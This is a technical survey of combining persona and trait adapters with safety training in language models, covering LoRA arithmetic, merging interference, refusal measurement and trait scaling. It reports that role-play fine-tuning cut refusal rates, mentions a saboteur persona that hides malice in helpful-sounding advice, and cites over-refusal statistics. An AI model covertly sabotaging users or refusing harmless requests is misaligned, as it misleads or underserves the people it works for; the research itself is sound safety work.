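# Combining persona adapters with safety training

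## What persona adapters and safety training are, and what it means to combine them without interference

A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. Its weights, billions of numbers arranged in matrices, store what it has learned. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, selected set of examples. Persona training is fine-tuning that changes the assistant's character, such as how warm or blunt it is. Safety training is fine-tuning that teaches the assistant to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A persona adapter stores the result of persona training in a small file separate from the model, so a developer can attach it, remove it or adjust its strength. It is less clear whether a developer can attach a persona adapter to a safe model and end up with both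 the character and the safety.

### Adapters and weight updates

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight and leaves the developer with a second model as large as the first. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. It leaves each original matrix W untouched and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then runs with

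W + c · BA

in place of W. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, the rank, is small. The coefficient c sets the strength: at 0 the adapter has no effect, and at 1 it has the strength it had in training. (LoRA also multiplies BA by a constant fixed before training, which can count as part of BA.)

A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 64, B and A have 262,144 entries each, so the adapter has 524,288 trainable numbers, about 3% of the original. At rank 4, it has about 0.2%. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the saved file for one customised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Storing a hundred customised versions, along with the one copy of the original model they share, takes about 354 gigabytes instead of the 35 terabytes needed for a hundred full copies.

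Training starts with B set to zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original. The system in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) relies on this to start every persona as the unmodified model. It has one adapter per persona on top of shared, frozen weights, and a set of coefficients determines how much each persona contributes to the combined model.

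Subtracting the starting weights from the fine-tuned weights gives the weight update. For an adapter, this is BA in every matrix the adapter touches. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced arithmetic with these updates, which they called task vectors, in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They fine-tuned an image model separately on each of eight tasks, then added updates together. Models with two updates kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate specialists, and the best model with all eight kept 91.2%. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, which is small by present standards, on toxic comments and subtracted the update from the original model. This lowered the share of toxic text from 4.8% to 0.8%.

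Merging is the general practice of combining several weight updates into one model without further training. In *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) say the most important condition is that the models share a starting model. Part of their reasoning is that, under some smoothness assumptions, averaging the weights of two trained models produces a model whose loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) exceeds the average of the two original losses by at most a constant times the squared distance between the two models' weights. Two models fine-tuned from the same start usually have weights that are close together, which limits the possible increase in loss.

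A small loss does not guarantee how the model will behave. Inside a single layer with input x, two adapters contribute B₁A₁x and B₂A₂x, which add together. But the network passes the sum through nonlinear functions to the next layer, where the second adapter works on inputs that the first has already changed. In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) looked for interference in the weights, for instance where one update raises an entry and another lowers it. For someone deploying the model, interference means any loss or distortion of one update's intended effect on behaviour caused by another update.

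### What the two kinds of training do

Anthropic and OpenAI both shape the character of their assistants in training, without publishing the full method. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open implementation in *Open Character Training*. They write a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger teacher model answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its instructions, and the smaller model being trained answers the same prompts without it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then moves the smaller model towards the teacher's answers and away from its own. Afterwards the smaller model writes descriptions of its own character and holds conversations with itself, and trains on 12,000 of these transcripts. Each of the two stages produces a rank-64 adapter. Maiya and colleagues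 add these together, so a single published persona is already a merge.

They did this for 11 personas on three models of 4 to 8 billion weights, and found little or no loss on common benchmarks. In their opening illustration, Llama 3.1 8B is asked where to buy steroids and declines in every persona shown. The sarcastic version jokes about the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the poetic one talks about rivers carving stone. In this example, character training changed only the style of the refusal. But this is a single prompt chosen as an illustration, and another of the 11 personas is a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice, so the same procedure can evidently change what a model says as well as how it says it.

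A trait adapter targets a single trait rather than a full persona. Each adapter in *Persona Cartography* (2026) raises or lowers one of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The adapters' effects add together roughly as expected on six models, but that result is for trait adapters combined with each other, not with safety training.

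The simplest form of safety training mixes ordinary questions and answers with harmful requests paired with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that a mix with about 5% refusal examples is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

Developers have since moved beyond a choice between answering and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. Supervised training first teaches the model to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that directs the user to something useful. Reinforcement learning then makes high-reward answers more likely. The reward is helpfulness times safety, each scored from 0 to 1, so a dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 gets no reward however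 helpful it is. A curt refusal that scores 1 for safety and, say, 0.2 for helpfulness gets 0.2, while a careful partial answer might get 0.7.

All of this changes the weights too, and that change is the safety update. Developers rarely keep it separate from the rest of the assistant's training. *Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) is an exception. It uses a second network to generate a safety adapter for the policies that apply to a given user, then adds the adapter to a frozen model. With every policy switched on, the share of safe responses from a 7-billion-weight reasoning model rose from 80.0% to 97.6%.

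### Why anyone would want the character as a separate module

A company that offers ten characters and has to satisfy five different safety policies in different countries would maintain fifty models if it trained every combination separately. With modules, it maintains fifteen adapters and one large model. Pathmanathan and Huang describe a similar problem with policies alone, since n policies that may or may not apply to a user make 2ⁿ possible combinations. Modules are also quick to exchange because, as Hu and colleagues point out, the large model stays in memory and the server swaps only the small matrices. If the safety training has a flaw, the company can in principle replace that part and leave the ten characters as they are.

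Telling a model in writing how to behave takes even fewer resources, but Maiya and colleagues found that trained characters are harder for users to break.

Separate character modules certainly save storage and some training, but they may not save much testing. If a character that passed its tests on one safe model can fail on the next, the company still has to check all fifty combinations. The case for separate modules therefore depends a good deal on how well a developer can predict the combined model's behavior from tests of its parts.

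### Three ways of putting them together

The most common arrangement is to train a persona adapter on an assistant that has already had safety training. Maiya and colleagues, for example, started from publicly released instruction-tuned models. "No interference" then means that the assistant refuses and answers as it did before the adapter was added. This did not hold in *Beware of Your Po!* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct to play 95 characters, one model per character. The average role-play score rose from 19.62 to 27.32, but the refusal rate on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 98.46% to 74.78%. Villain roles reduced safety more than other roles did. These were whole fictional characters, such as Po the kung fu panda, so an adapter for a single trait like extraversion may not cause as large a drop.

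A developer can instead train the persona update and the safety update separately from one shared base and add both:

base + a · (persona update) + b · (safety update)

The base may be a raw text predictor or an assistant that already refuses a fair number of requests. The attraction of this method is that the developer can adjust a and b independently. "No interference" is a stronger demand here, because each update should have as much effect when combined as it has alone, even though neither was trained with the other in mind. The closest study, *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (Zhu, Li and Cai, 2026), merged a safety adapter with adapters for skills such as programming, but none of its adapters was for a persona.

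The remaining possibility is to train for both, either at once on mixed data or one after the other. Joint training produces a single update that can't be separated into persona and safety parts. Sequential training produces two updates, but the second starts from weights the first has changed, so it may not suit the original base model. The sensible standard for "no interference" is then that the combined model should be as much in character as a persona-only model and as safe as a safety-only one. Zhao and colleagues tried a version of joint training that teaches the role as usual but keeps the model close to its original answers on training examples that look risky for that role. Over ten roles and three sets of harmful requests, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate was 95.06% before any role-play training, 72.97% after ordinary role-play training and 87.08% after theirs, which therefore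 recovered a bit under two-thirds of the loss. The two trained versions had almost equal role-play scores.

### Four conditions for success

A combined model succeeds if it expresses the trait, refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones and keeps its general ability. Each of these needs its own measurement.

Researchers usually measure the trait by having another language model grade the answers. Maiya and colleagues used a less direct test. They told the assistant to choose one of two traits and adopt it without saying which, then had a judge model guess the choice from the answer. They used 25,000 such guesses to rank about 150 traits.

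The two conditions about requests, refusing harmful ones and answering harmless ones, need separate refusal rates. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five Arabic-capable models on refusals only. Refusal of harmful prompts reached its ceiling within a few steps, but refusal of harmless prompts rose nearly as high, passing 80% by step 10 in three of the models and by step 30 in the other two. The training would have looked successful if only harmful prompts had been tested. Ordinary training can also cause over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests, in a milder form. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that instruction tuning made attacks succeed less often but also made the models refuse more harmless prompts.

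"Refuses harmful requests" is shorthand, since a reply can be harmless without being a refusal. The attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer, is therefore not simply 100% minus the refusal rate. When Zbib and colleagues had people read a sample of responses, they found 44 replies to harmful prompts that were not effective refusals. Of these, 25 were harmful, and the rest were partial refusals that leaked something, confused replies and a few safe redirections. GPT-5-style training deliberately widens the gap between the two measures, because a general answer that leaves out the dangerous details is neither a refusal nor a failure. Personas also make refusals harder to detect. A program that searches for "I can't help with that" would probably miss a refusal phrased in a persona's imagery of rivers and stone, and would wrongly record a drop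 in safety.

General ability belongs on the list partly because a broken model can score well on the other measures. For example, a model that produces only garbled text gives no harmful answers.

### Comparing four models

A combined model that refuses too little does not reveal the cause by itself. The persona may lower refusal whatever it is combined with, or the two updates may get in each other's way. Telling these apart takes four models tested on the same prompts: the base, the base with the persona update, the base with the safety update, and the base with both. Let m stand for any one of the measurements. If the two changes simply add up, then

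predicted m(both) = m(persona only) + m(safety only) − m(base)

with the base subtracted once because both of the other terms already contain it. The interaction is whatever the prediction misses:

interaction = m(both) − m(persona only) − m(safety only) + m(base)

The formula's result depends on the scale used for m, which can be a percentage or the log-odds. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the ratio of requests refused to requests not refused. It is 0 when 50% are refused and has no upper or lower limit. In an invented example, the persona subtracts 2 from the log-odds of refusing a harmful request and the safety update adds 2.

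| Model | Log-odds of refusal | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 88.1% |
| Persona only | 0 | 50.0% |
| Safety only | 4 | 98.2% |
| Both | 2 | 88.1% |

In log-odds the prediction is 0 + 4 − 2 = 2, which matches the combined model exactly, so the interaction is zero. In percentages the prediction is 50.0 + 98.2 − 88.1 = 60.1%, but the combined model refuses 88.1%. That is an interaction of 28 points, and a reader of the percentages might conclude that the updates help each other. The interaction appears because refusal rates can't exceed 100%. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises the refusal rate by only 10.1 points in a model that already refuses 88.1% of harmful requests, compared with 38.1 points in one that refuses half.

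Log-odds seem a better scale than percentages for asking how two updates combine, if only because adding percentage changes can give impossible results. If two updates each raise refusal from 88.1% to 98.2%, adding their effects gives 108.3%. Zhu and colleagues similarly work with logits, the raw scores from which a model computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. They add the logits of the two single-update models, subtract those of the base model, convert the result to probabilities and compare these with the output of the model that has both updates. They call this a chosen definition of additivity, and other definitions would be legitimate.

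Users, however, experience the percentages. In the invented case, the safety-only model fails to refuse 1.8% of harmful requests and the combined model 11.9%, more than six times as many. The developer has lost most of the benefit of the safety update even though the interaction in log-odds is zero. Two updates can be additive and still interfere badly, because the persona takes away as much as the safety training adds.

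A developer who adds a persona adapter to a released assistant usually has only half of the models needed for the comparison, the safe model with and without the persona. A version of the same assistant without safety training seldom exists, and the underlying base model also lacks all the other instruction tuning. Zhao and colleagues measured a drop from 98.46% to 74.78%, or about 3.1 in log-odds. This is clearly interference, but comparing two models doesn't reveal how much of the drop the same role-play training would have caused in a model without safety training.

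## Training trait adapters, scaling them and adding them together

Experiments that combine trait adapters matter for safety even when none of the adapters is a safety update, because they show how well a developer can predict the effect of a combination under favourable conditions, with one starting model, one training recipe and traits that are meant to be distinct. *Persona Cartography* gives the fullest account. It trained ten adapters for each model, one to raise and one to lower each of five traits. Only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went through every test, so the results below are for that model unless another is named.

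### From a constitution to an adapter

The recipe is a modified version of the one by Maiya and colleagues. Every constitution is short and describes an assistant that is high in the trait, is not low in it, and does not vary on the other four. A line for low conscientiousness, for instance, describes an assistant as "unprepared, ineffective, self-doubting".

Next come the preference pairs. A teacher model reads the constitution and writes two answers to each prompt, one for the student model to prefer and one for it to reject. One of the training prompts is "How do I stop missing deadlines at work?" For an adapter that raises conscientiousness, the preferred answer might set out a calendar with time to spare before each deadline, and the rejected one might suggest seeing how the week goes. DPO then trains the student on the difference between the two. For a prompt x with preferred answer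 y₊ and rejected answer y₋, it minimises

−log σ( β · [ log(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the student gives an answer, π₀ is that probability before training, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β was 0.1 in Maiya and colleagues' runs. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, so whatever the two answers have in common mostly cancels.

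So it matters which model writes the rejected answer. In the original recipe, the student wrote it and the teacher, a larger model from a different developer, wrote the chosen one. The teacher's answers differ from the student's in length, layout, vocabulary and accuracy as well as character, and DPO rewards all of these differences alike. When one model writes both answers, they differ mainly in character.

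Persona Cartography tried both kinds of pairs. With teacher-written pairs, the traits were less correlated with one another, and the raising and lowering adapters moved a trait in opposite directions more reliably. Along the four main directions in which the adapters' weights differed, each raising adapter also lay on the opposite side of the unmodified model from its lowering counterpart. Adapters trained on the other kind of pairs did not show this pattern in their weights.

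A follow-up project tested the pairing more rigorously. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), a draft from September, describes 134 adapters on Qwen3.5-4B, each trained for a single adjective. The project also trained 100 control adapters on the same texts, but swapped the preferred and rejected answers in half of each trait's pairs. In the real set, adjectives from the same end of a Big Five trait produced updates with an average cosine similarity of +0.24, and adjectives from opposite ends averaged −0.08. (Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones.) In the control set, related adjectives showed almost no tendency to cluster. The clustering evidently depended on pairs that consistently favoured the same side, not just on text about the trait.

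The last stage is fine-tuning on the student's own in-character text. In Maiya and colleagues' version, 10,000 transcripts are the student's answers to ten prompts asking it to reflect on itself, and the other 2,000 are ten-turn conversations in which it plays both speakers. They describe a nonchalant Llama model that expanded its name to "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

The follow-up project examined this stage separately and found that much of its effect is common to all traits. About 15% of each second-stage adapter's squared norm (the sum of its squared entries) lay along a single direction that all 134 shared. Adding only this direction to the unmodified model raised in-character first-person replies from 0 to 46%. One answer that had begun "Here are a few options for the message" now began "I feel a sharp tug in my chest right now". The stage also helps with the traits, since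 for eight of ten trait directions the finished persona moved its own trait further than the first stage alone did. But it makes every persona talk about itself, whether or not its constitution calls for that.

Persona Cartography trained adapters at rank 64, then compressed them and found that both the trait and the model's general ability held up well even at rank 1. A rank-1 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,192 numbers, compared with 524,288 at rank 64. It measures how far the input points in one direction and adds a proportional amount of one output direction. An adapter makes such an update to many matrices at once, so even at rank 1 the trait is not a single change to the model. The paper leaves open whether training at rank 1 from the start would work as well as compressing afterwards.

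### Leakage and the control adapter

All ten adapters moved their own trait more than any other, but each also moved other traits to some extent. In the follow-up project, *OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)* (2026) repeats the comparison on Qwen3.5-4B in four ways, and the intended trait moved most in 8, 7, 8 and 8 cases out of ten. One of the four used adapters trained from Persona Cartography's constitutions, though with the preference stage only. All ten of these adapters moved their trait in the intended direction, but by very different amounts. The extraversion amplifier covered 64% of the room left on the judge's scale, and the emotional stability amplifier covered only 10%.

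Some leakage probably comes from the training data. If the teacher tends to write conscientious characters as calm, the pairs teach both traits, despite the constitution's instruction to leave the other traits unchanged. The Big Five traits are somewhat correlated in people, so a teacher trained on human writing has many opportunities to learn the association.

Part of a trait adapter's effect comes from the training pipeline rather than the trait. Persona Cartography tested this by training a control adapter in the same way, but with a constitution saying that the assistant should not vary on any of the five traits. If the pipeline were neutral, this adapter would have had almost no effect. But it had a large effect on how often the model apologized when a user wrongly objected to a correct answer, almost as large as that of the adapter for raising agreeableness. It also changed how often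 Google's Gemma-3-27B expressed frustration over impossible puzzles.

A comparison with the unmodified model alone would have put most of the apology effect down to agreeableness. Using the control splits the total in two:

m(trait) − m(base) = [m(trait) − m(control)] + [m(control) − m(base)]

where m is any measurement, the first bracket is closer to the effect of the trait and the second is the effect of the pipeline. The split is imperfect, because a constitution that asks for steadiness on five traits may itself create a rather steady character. The team considers this a likely explanation for some of the control's effects.

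For a developer combining personas with safety training, the four-model comparison therefore needs two more models: the control adapter alone, and the control adapter with the safety update. Without them, a fall in refusal after adding an extraversion adapter could come from extraversion or from another round of fine-tuning. Removing the adapters' common bias afterwards is difficult. The team found one direction in the weights that separated all ten adapters from the unmodified model and tried shifting the adapters along it, but the adapters then lost their traits.

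### Scaling one trait

In *Persona Cartography*, the target trait rose or fell fairly steadily with the adapter's coefficient on all six models. How far it could move depended on the model's starting score. Unmodified Llama already scored about 2 for openness on a judge's scale from −4 to 4, so an adapter could raise that score by at most about 2 points but could lower it by about 6.

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, measured scaling more finely on the same Llama model. They fine-tuned one copy of the model for each of ten conditions, high or low on each Big Five trait, using 10,000 conversations per condition. This gave ten weight updates, which they stored at full size rather than as thin matrices. They scaled each update by 20 coefficients from 0.1 to 2.0 and added each scaled version separately, which made 200 models. Every model answered the 44 items of the Big Five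 Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire, as if in an interview, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5. On a sample of 400 replies, its scores correlated with human scores at 0.92.

The coefficient and the trait score had a correlation above 0.9. Changing the coefficient could move agreeableness anywhere from 1.1 to 4.9, almost the full scale, whereas a rival method that adjusts individual neurons covered only 3.0 to 4.2. Coefficients above 1 made the trait stronger than in the fine-tuned model. At 1.0 the disagreeable version wrote that it was only interested in people who could help it, and at 2.0 it told the reader "you're just a pawn in my game".

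Despite this high correlation, equal increases in the coefficient can strengthen the trait by different amounts. The model fine-tuned for high openness already scores 5.0, the maximum, so doubling its update cannot raise the score. The update's other effects have no such ceiling and can keep growing. A developer who watches only the trait score may see no change between coefficients of 1 and 2, even as the model becomes less like the one that passed its safety tests.

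### Adding adapters correctly

To add two adapters exactly, a developer multiplies out each one first and then adds the products:

W + c₁B₁A₁ + c₂B₂A₂

The tempting shortcut is to add the thin matrices and multiply afterwards, since they are what the adapter files contain. That gives a different result:

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

Neither adapter contains the last two terms on its own. In each adapter, A determines which input features the adapter responds to, and B determines what it adds. B₁A₂ therefore adds the first adapter's response whenever the second adapter's features appear. If the first adapter makes answers warmer and the second makes them briefer, this term might add warmth where the answer only needed to be briefer.

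A tiny case makes the size of the error clear. Let B₁ be the column (1, 0) and A₁ the row (1, 0), and let B₂ and A₂ be the column and row (0, 1). The correct sum and the shortcut are

| Method | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply, then add | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Add, then multiply | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Half the entries in the second result are unwanted, and they depend on an arbitrary choice of signs. Reversing every sign in both B₂ and A₂ leaves the second adapter unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel in the product, but the shortcut then gives rows of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Two files that describe the same adapter would therefore produce different merged models.

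The coefficient c should multiply only one of the two matrices, B or A. Multiplying both scales the update by c², so an adapter meant to run at half strength runs at a quarter. With c = −1, the update doesn't change, which would confuse someone trying to reverse a trait.

The exact sum of two adapters can be stored as a single low-rank adapter. Placing c₁B₁ and c₂B₂ side by side and stacking A₁ on top of A₂ gives two larger matrices whose product is c₁B₁A₁ + c₂B₂A₂. Two rank-64 adapters become one rank-128 adapter. Compressing it back to rank 64 would generally lose some information, though the rank-1 result suggests that the traits might survive.

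The sum also has to include the constant by which LoRA multiplies BA. Under the usual convention, this constant is alpha divided by rank. Maiya and colleagues used an alpha of 128 and a rank of 64, which gives a constant of 2. The follow-up project left this factor out when it set its unit of strength. According to its methods page, *Steering, judging and the ceiling on both*, an audit later found that a coefficient of 2 in its experiments had meant one adapter's worth of change, not two.

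All of this guarantees only that the weights are right, not that the behaviour adds up as well.

### Two traits together

The Persona Cartography team combined an adapter that lowers conscientiousness with one that raises extraversion. Conscientiousness ended up close to where the first adapter alone had put it, and extraversion close to where the second alone had. In another test, the team varied the strengths of openness and neuroticism adapters together, and the two traits moved more or less independently. The team bases its statement that adapters combine "approximately additively" on these results.

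Openness, agreeableness and neuroticism, which neither adapter in the first pair targets, were harder to predict. This is to be expected, because the combined change in an untargeted trait consists of two small side effects plus any interaction between them, and even a modest interaction can be as large as the total the developer is trying to predict. A targeted trait is easier to predict because one adapter supplies nearly all of the change, provided the other has little effect on that trait.

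None of the constitutions is meant to change refusal, so it is an untargeted trait for all these adapters. The reassuring part of the two-trait result therefore concerns the targeted traits, which a safety team would worry about least.

The follow-up project found weaker additivity even for traits. It mixed its own directions for the five traits in ten ways and compared the judged behaviour with the sum of the separate effects. The median error was 53% of the predicted change, and 2.5 times what noise in the judge's scores would explain. If the sum predicted a rise of 2 points, it was typically off by about 1 point. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* concludes that the traits cannot be adjusted independently, which seems fair for a 4-billion-weight model and directions averaged over many adjectives. This does not directly contradict *Persona Cartography*, which used purpose-built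 adapters on mostly larger models. But "approximately" allows for a wide range of errors, and a developer who needs refusal to stay within a point or two would want an error figure.

### Five traits together

Sun and colleagues then added five updates at once, one for each trait. There are 32 ways to choose high or low on five traits, and they built each at four strengths, from 0.1 to 0.4 per update, making 128 models. They also tried two methods meant to reduce interference: DARE, which randomly drops entries from each update and enlarges the rest to compensate, and TIES-Merging. For comparison, they prompted the unmodified model with a description of the desired character, using adjectives qualified by words such as "very" or "a bit". The figures below are correlations between intended strength and questionnaire score, averaged over the five traits.

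| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 0.575 | 0.548 |
| Addition with DARE | 0.646 | 0.613 |
| TIES-Merging | 0.577 | 0.313 |
| TIES-Merging with DARE | 0.623 | 0.608 |
| Prompting | 0.834 | 0.883 |

Sun and colleagues read the fall in correlation from above 0.9 to 0.575 as evidence of interference, and note that all ten updates overlapped, with cosine similarities above 0.3. The fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because coefficients went up to 2.0 in the single-trait test and only to 0.4 in the five-trait test. A narrower range lowers a correlation even if nothing else changes, because the differences in score shrink while the random scatter does not.

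Narrowing the range of coefficients can greatly reduce the correlation. Suppose a trait score follows a straight line with constant scatter, and correlates with the coefficient at 0.95 over the range from −2.0 to 2.0, counting low-trait updates as negative. Over the range from −0.4 to 0.4, the same line and scatter give a correlation of about 0.57, which is almost exactly the five-trait result, without any interference between updates. The real scores may not follow a straight line, so this does not prove that the updates did not interfere with each other. But the drop in correlation alone is not enough to determine how much damage the merging did.

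The gain from DARE is better evidence, since both figures come from the same range of coefficients. If thinning out the updates makes the traits easier to control, the updates were probably interfering with each other to some extent. Prompting's lead is also real for users, even though the prompts could use their whole range and the updates could not. Sun and colleagues stopped at 0.4 because the model got worse at following instructions beyond that. In a separate analysis of word choice in 300-word self-descriptions, every method did poorly, and addition with DARE (0.304) did slightly better than prompting (0.289).

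The overlap between the updates may come from how Sun and colleagues trained them. They fine-tuned the model to imitate conversations, with no rejected answers, so each update also contains whatever the conversations have in common, such as a chatty human tone. Even the updates for high and low extraversion therefore point partly in the same direction. *Persona Cartography* trains on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, which cancels much of the common content, and every raising adapter has a negative cosine similarity with its lowering counterpart. No one has compared the two kinds of training in an otherwise identical five-trait test, but the difference suggests that some of the interference people attribute to merging comes from the training data.

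Shared content also builds up faster than the traits do when adapters are added together. In the follow-up project's second-stage adapters, 15% of the squared norm is common to all. If five of them are added at equal strength and their remaining parts are unrelated, the common part becomes five times as large, while the remainder becomes only √5 times as large. The common share of the squared norm rises to 3.75 / (3.75 + 4.25), or about 47%. A side effect of the common part that is barely noticeable in one adapter could therefore become one of the main features of a five-trait mixture.

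### Why a total of 2 is not a general limit

Sun and colleagues saw instruction-following decline when the five coefficients summed to more than 2. The Persona Cartography team scaled five adapters at random and tested the mixtures on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Scores probably dropped little up to a total of about 2, and a drop became much more likely above it, though the outcome varied considerably with the adapters involved. Applying the same limit to the combined total for a persona and a safety update would be speculative.

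The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both results come from the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Persona Cartography found that larger models degraded much less. A coefficient also multiplies an update whose norm depends on the learning rate, the amount of data and the constant in the LoRA formula, so the same coefficient can produce changes of different sizes. The adapters in Persona Cartography all had about the same norm, so their coefficients can be compared with each other, but not with those of another project or a safety update.

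Sun and colleagues' own results rule out the simplest explanation, that a model breaks once it moves a certain distance from its starting weights. A single update at a coefficient of 2.0 caused no noticeable decline. Five updates of equal norm with coefficients summing to 2 can never move the weights further than that, and they would match it only if all five pointed in exactly the same direction. With pairwise cosine similarities of 0.3, five updates at 0.4 have a combined norm of

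0.4 × √(5 + 20 × 0.3) ≈ 1.33

times that of one update, compared with 2 for the single update. The mixture runs into trouble close to a point where its total change is still the smaller one. What the updates do to each other must matter as well as how large they are.

It can also be hard to tell when a model has broken. In a side experiment, Persona Cartography ran the pipeline on a model trained only on text from before 1930, then asked it how one resists returning to a distracting place or habit. The unmodified model wrote a long paragraph recommending, among other things, the cares of a prosperous business. With the adapter for lowering conscientiousness at a coefficient of 2, it answered only "by not going back." The adapter could have given the model a very lazy character, or it could have damaged the model.

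### Adding a trait to a model that has changed in other ways

A persona adapter for a safety-trained model may have to work on weights other than those it was trained on. Persona Cartography tested this by averaging the weights of the raw text predictor and the finished assistant in different proportions. The adapters still worked on a model only a quarter of the way from the raw predictor to the assistant. Results got worse closer to the raw predictor, but Persona Cartography could not determine whether the adapters had failed or the model had stopped answering questionnaires properly.

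Sun and colleagues added their updates to models with quite different training. Llama fine-tuned to play Beethoven scored 2.4 for extraversion, and 3.9 after they added the extraversion update. A Korean version of Llama went from 3.15 to 4.44 with an update made from English conversations, but became slightly worse at following instructions.

These are the closest cases here to combining a persona with another kind of training. Sun and colleagues gave the personality update a coefficient of 1.4 and the other update 0.6, and the Korean model kept its Korean well enough. A coefficient of 0.6 may not be enough for a safety update, because refusing most dangerous requests does not make a model mostly safe, and none of these tests included a harmful request.

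Combining a prompt and an adapter for the same trait has less effect than the sum of their separate effects. In the follow-up project, the researchers measured how far a model's internal activity moved towards a trait, setting the effect of a written constitution in the prompt at 1.00. The adapter alone scored 0.70, and the two together scored 1.18 rather than the 1.70 expected if their effects simply added. An operator who adds a persona prompt to a model that already has the matching adapter can therefore expect the effect to increase, but to less than double.

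### Adding directions to activations instead

Activation steering leaves the weights alone and changes the numbers that pass between layers while the model runs. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, built a steering direction for each end of the Big Five traits. They prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to show a trait and then to suppress it, averaged the activations in each case, and took the difference. During use they add this direction v to the activations h at a single layer:

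h + αv

where the coefficient α sets the strength. Scaling works much as it does for adapters. At coefficients of −1, 0, 1 and 2, the outgoing direction gave scores of 23.2, 45.4, 85.0 and 97.7 out of 100.

Adding directions works better than adding adapters, at least in the cases tested. With the outgoing direction's coefficient fixed at 1, raising the compassionate direction's from −1 to 2 increased agreeableness from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion stayed between 84.2 and 86.1. Effects also added up for carelessness, which neither the inventive nor the nervous direction targets. The unsteered model scored 2.8 on carelessness, the inventive direction alone added 0.7, and the nervous direction alone added 7.7. The model with both directions scored 11.2, exactly the sum of these figures.

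Part of the reason is that both directions are added at the same layer and do not depend on the input, so the model receives exactly their sum there, and only later layers can distort it. Adapters, by contrast, change many layers, so they also alter each other's inputs. The choice of examples may also have helped. Feng and colleagues call their directions approximately orthogonal (nearly at right angles), but calm and dependable have a cosine similarity of 0.751, and outgoing and careless 0.635. They picked the inventive and nervous directions for the carelessness test because those two are nearly unrelated. Adding two directions that overlap heavily would be a stricter test.

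On a standard personality test, steering scored 9.60 and fine-tuning with an adapter scored 9.61. However, Maiya and colleagues found that trained characters were harder to break than steered or prompted ones, so steering lets traits add cleanly but makes the character less robust than training does.

Feng and colleagues tested safety for only one trait at a time. With each direction added at a coefficient of 1, the attack success rate on AdvBench ranged from 20.5% to 29.8%, compared with 25.3% for the unsteered model. They advise developers to check combined directions for safety before deployment, but they report no such check and no experiment with a separate safety update. It is therefore unknown whether effects on refusal add up as neatly as effects on carelessness did, even for this method, which has the cleanest arithmetic.

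## Subtracting an adapter, and when updates cancel

Subtracting an adapter that makes a model more extraverted should make the model less extraverted. Song and Zheng give the usual intuition that an update moves the weights towards some capability, so reversing the update moves them away from it. But a model can become less extraverted without becoming a convincing introvert, because the update changes more than extraversion.

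### Three meanings of cancellation

People use "cancel" for three different things, which need different remedies.

In reversal, a developer gives an update a negative coefficient, usually −1. A coefficient of −1 restores the earlier weights if the model already contains the update. Otherwise, it produces weights that no training run has reached.

Entries can also cancel when two updates are added, if they have opposite signs. TIES-Merging detects these sign conflicts. If the two entries are equally large, their sum is zero, and both updates lose any effect they had through that weight.

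Finally, two updates can both be fully present in the weights and push the same behaviour in opposite directions. The persona and safety updates in the earlier log-odds example could offset each other this way even if no weight has opposite signs in the two updates, so resolving sign conflicts would not help. The effects may also balance only on the prompts the developer tested, since one may be larger on other prompts.

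The norm of the sum helps to tell the last two apart. Two equally large updates at right angles have a sum 1.41 times as large as either one. The sum is smaller if their entries largely cancel. If a merged model has lost its refusals but the sum has its full norm, the updates probably have opposing effects rather than entries that cancelled.

### Subtracting ten personality updates

Sun and colleagues subtracted each of their ten updates from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at full strength, then gave each resulting model the same personality questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5.

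| Model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| Minus the high-trait update | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
| Minus the low-trait update | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

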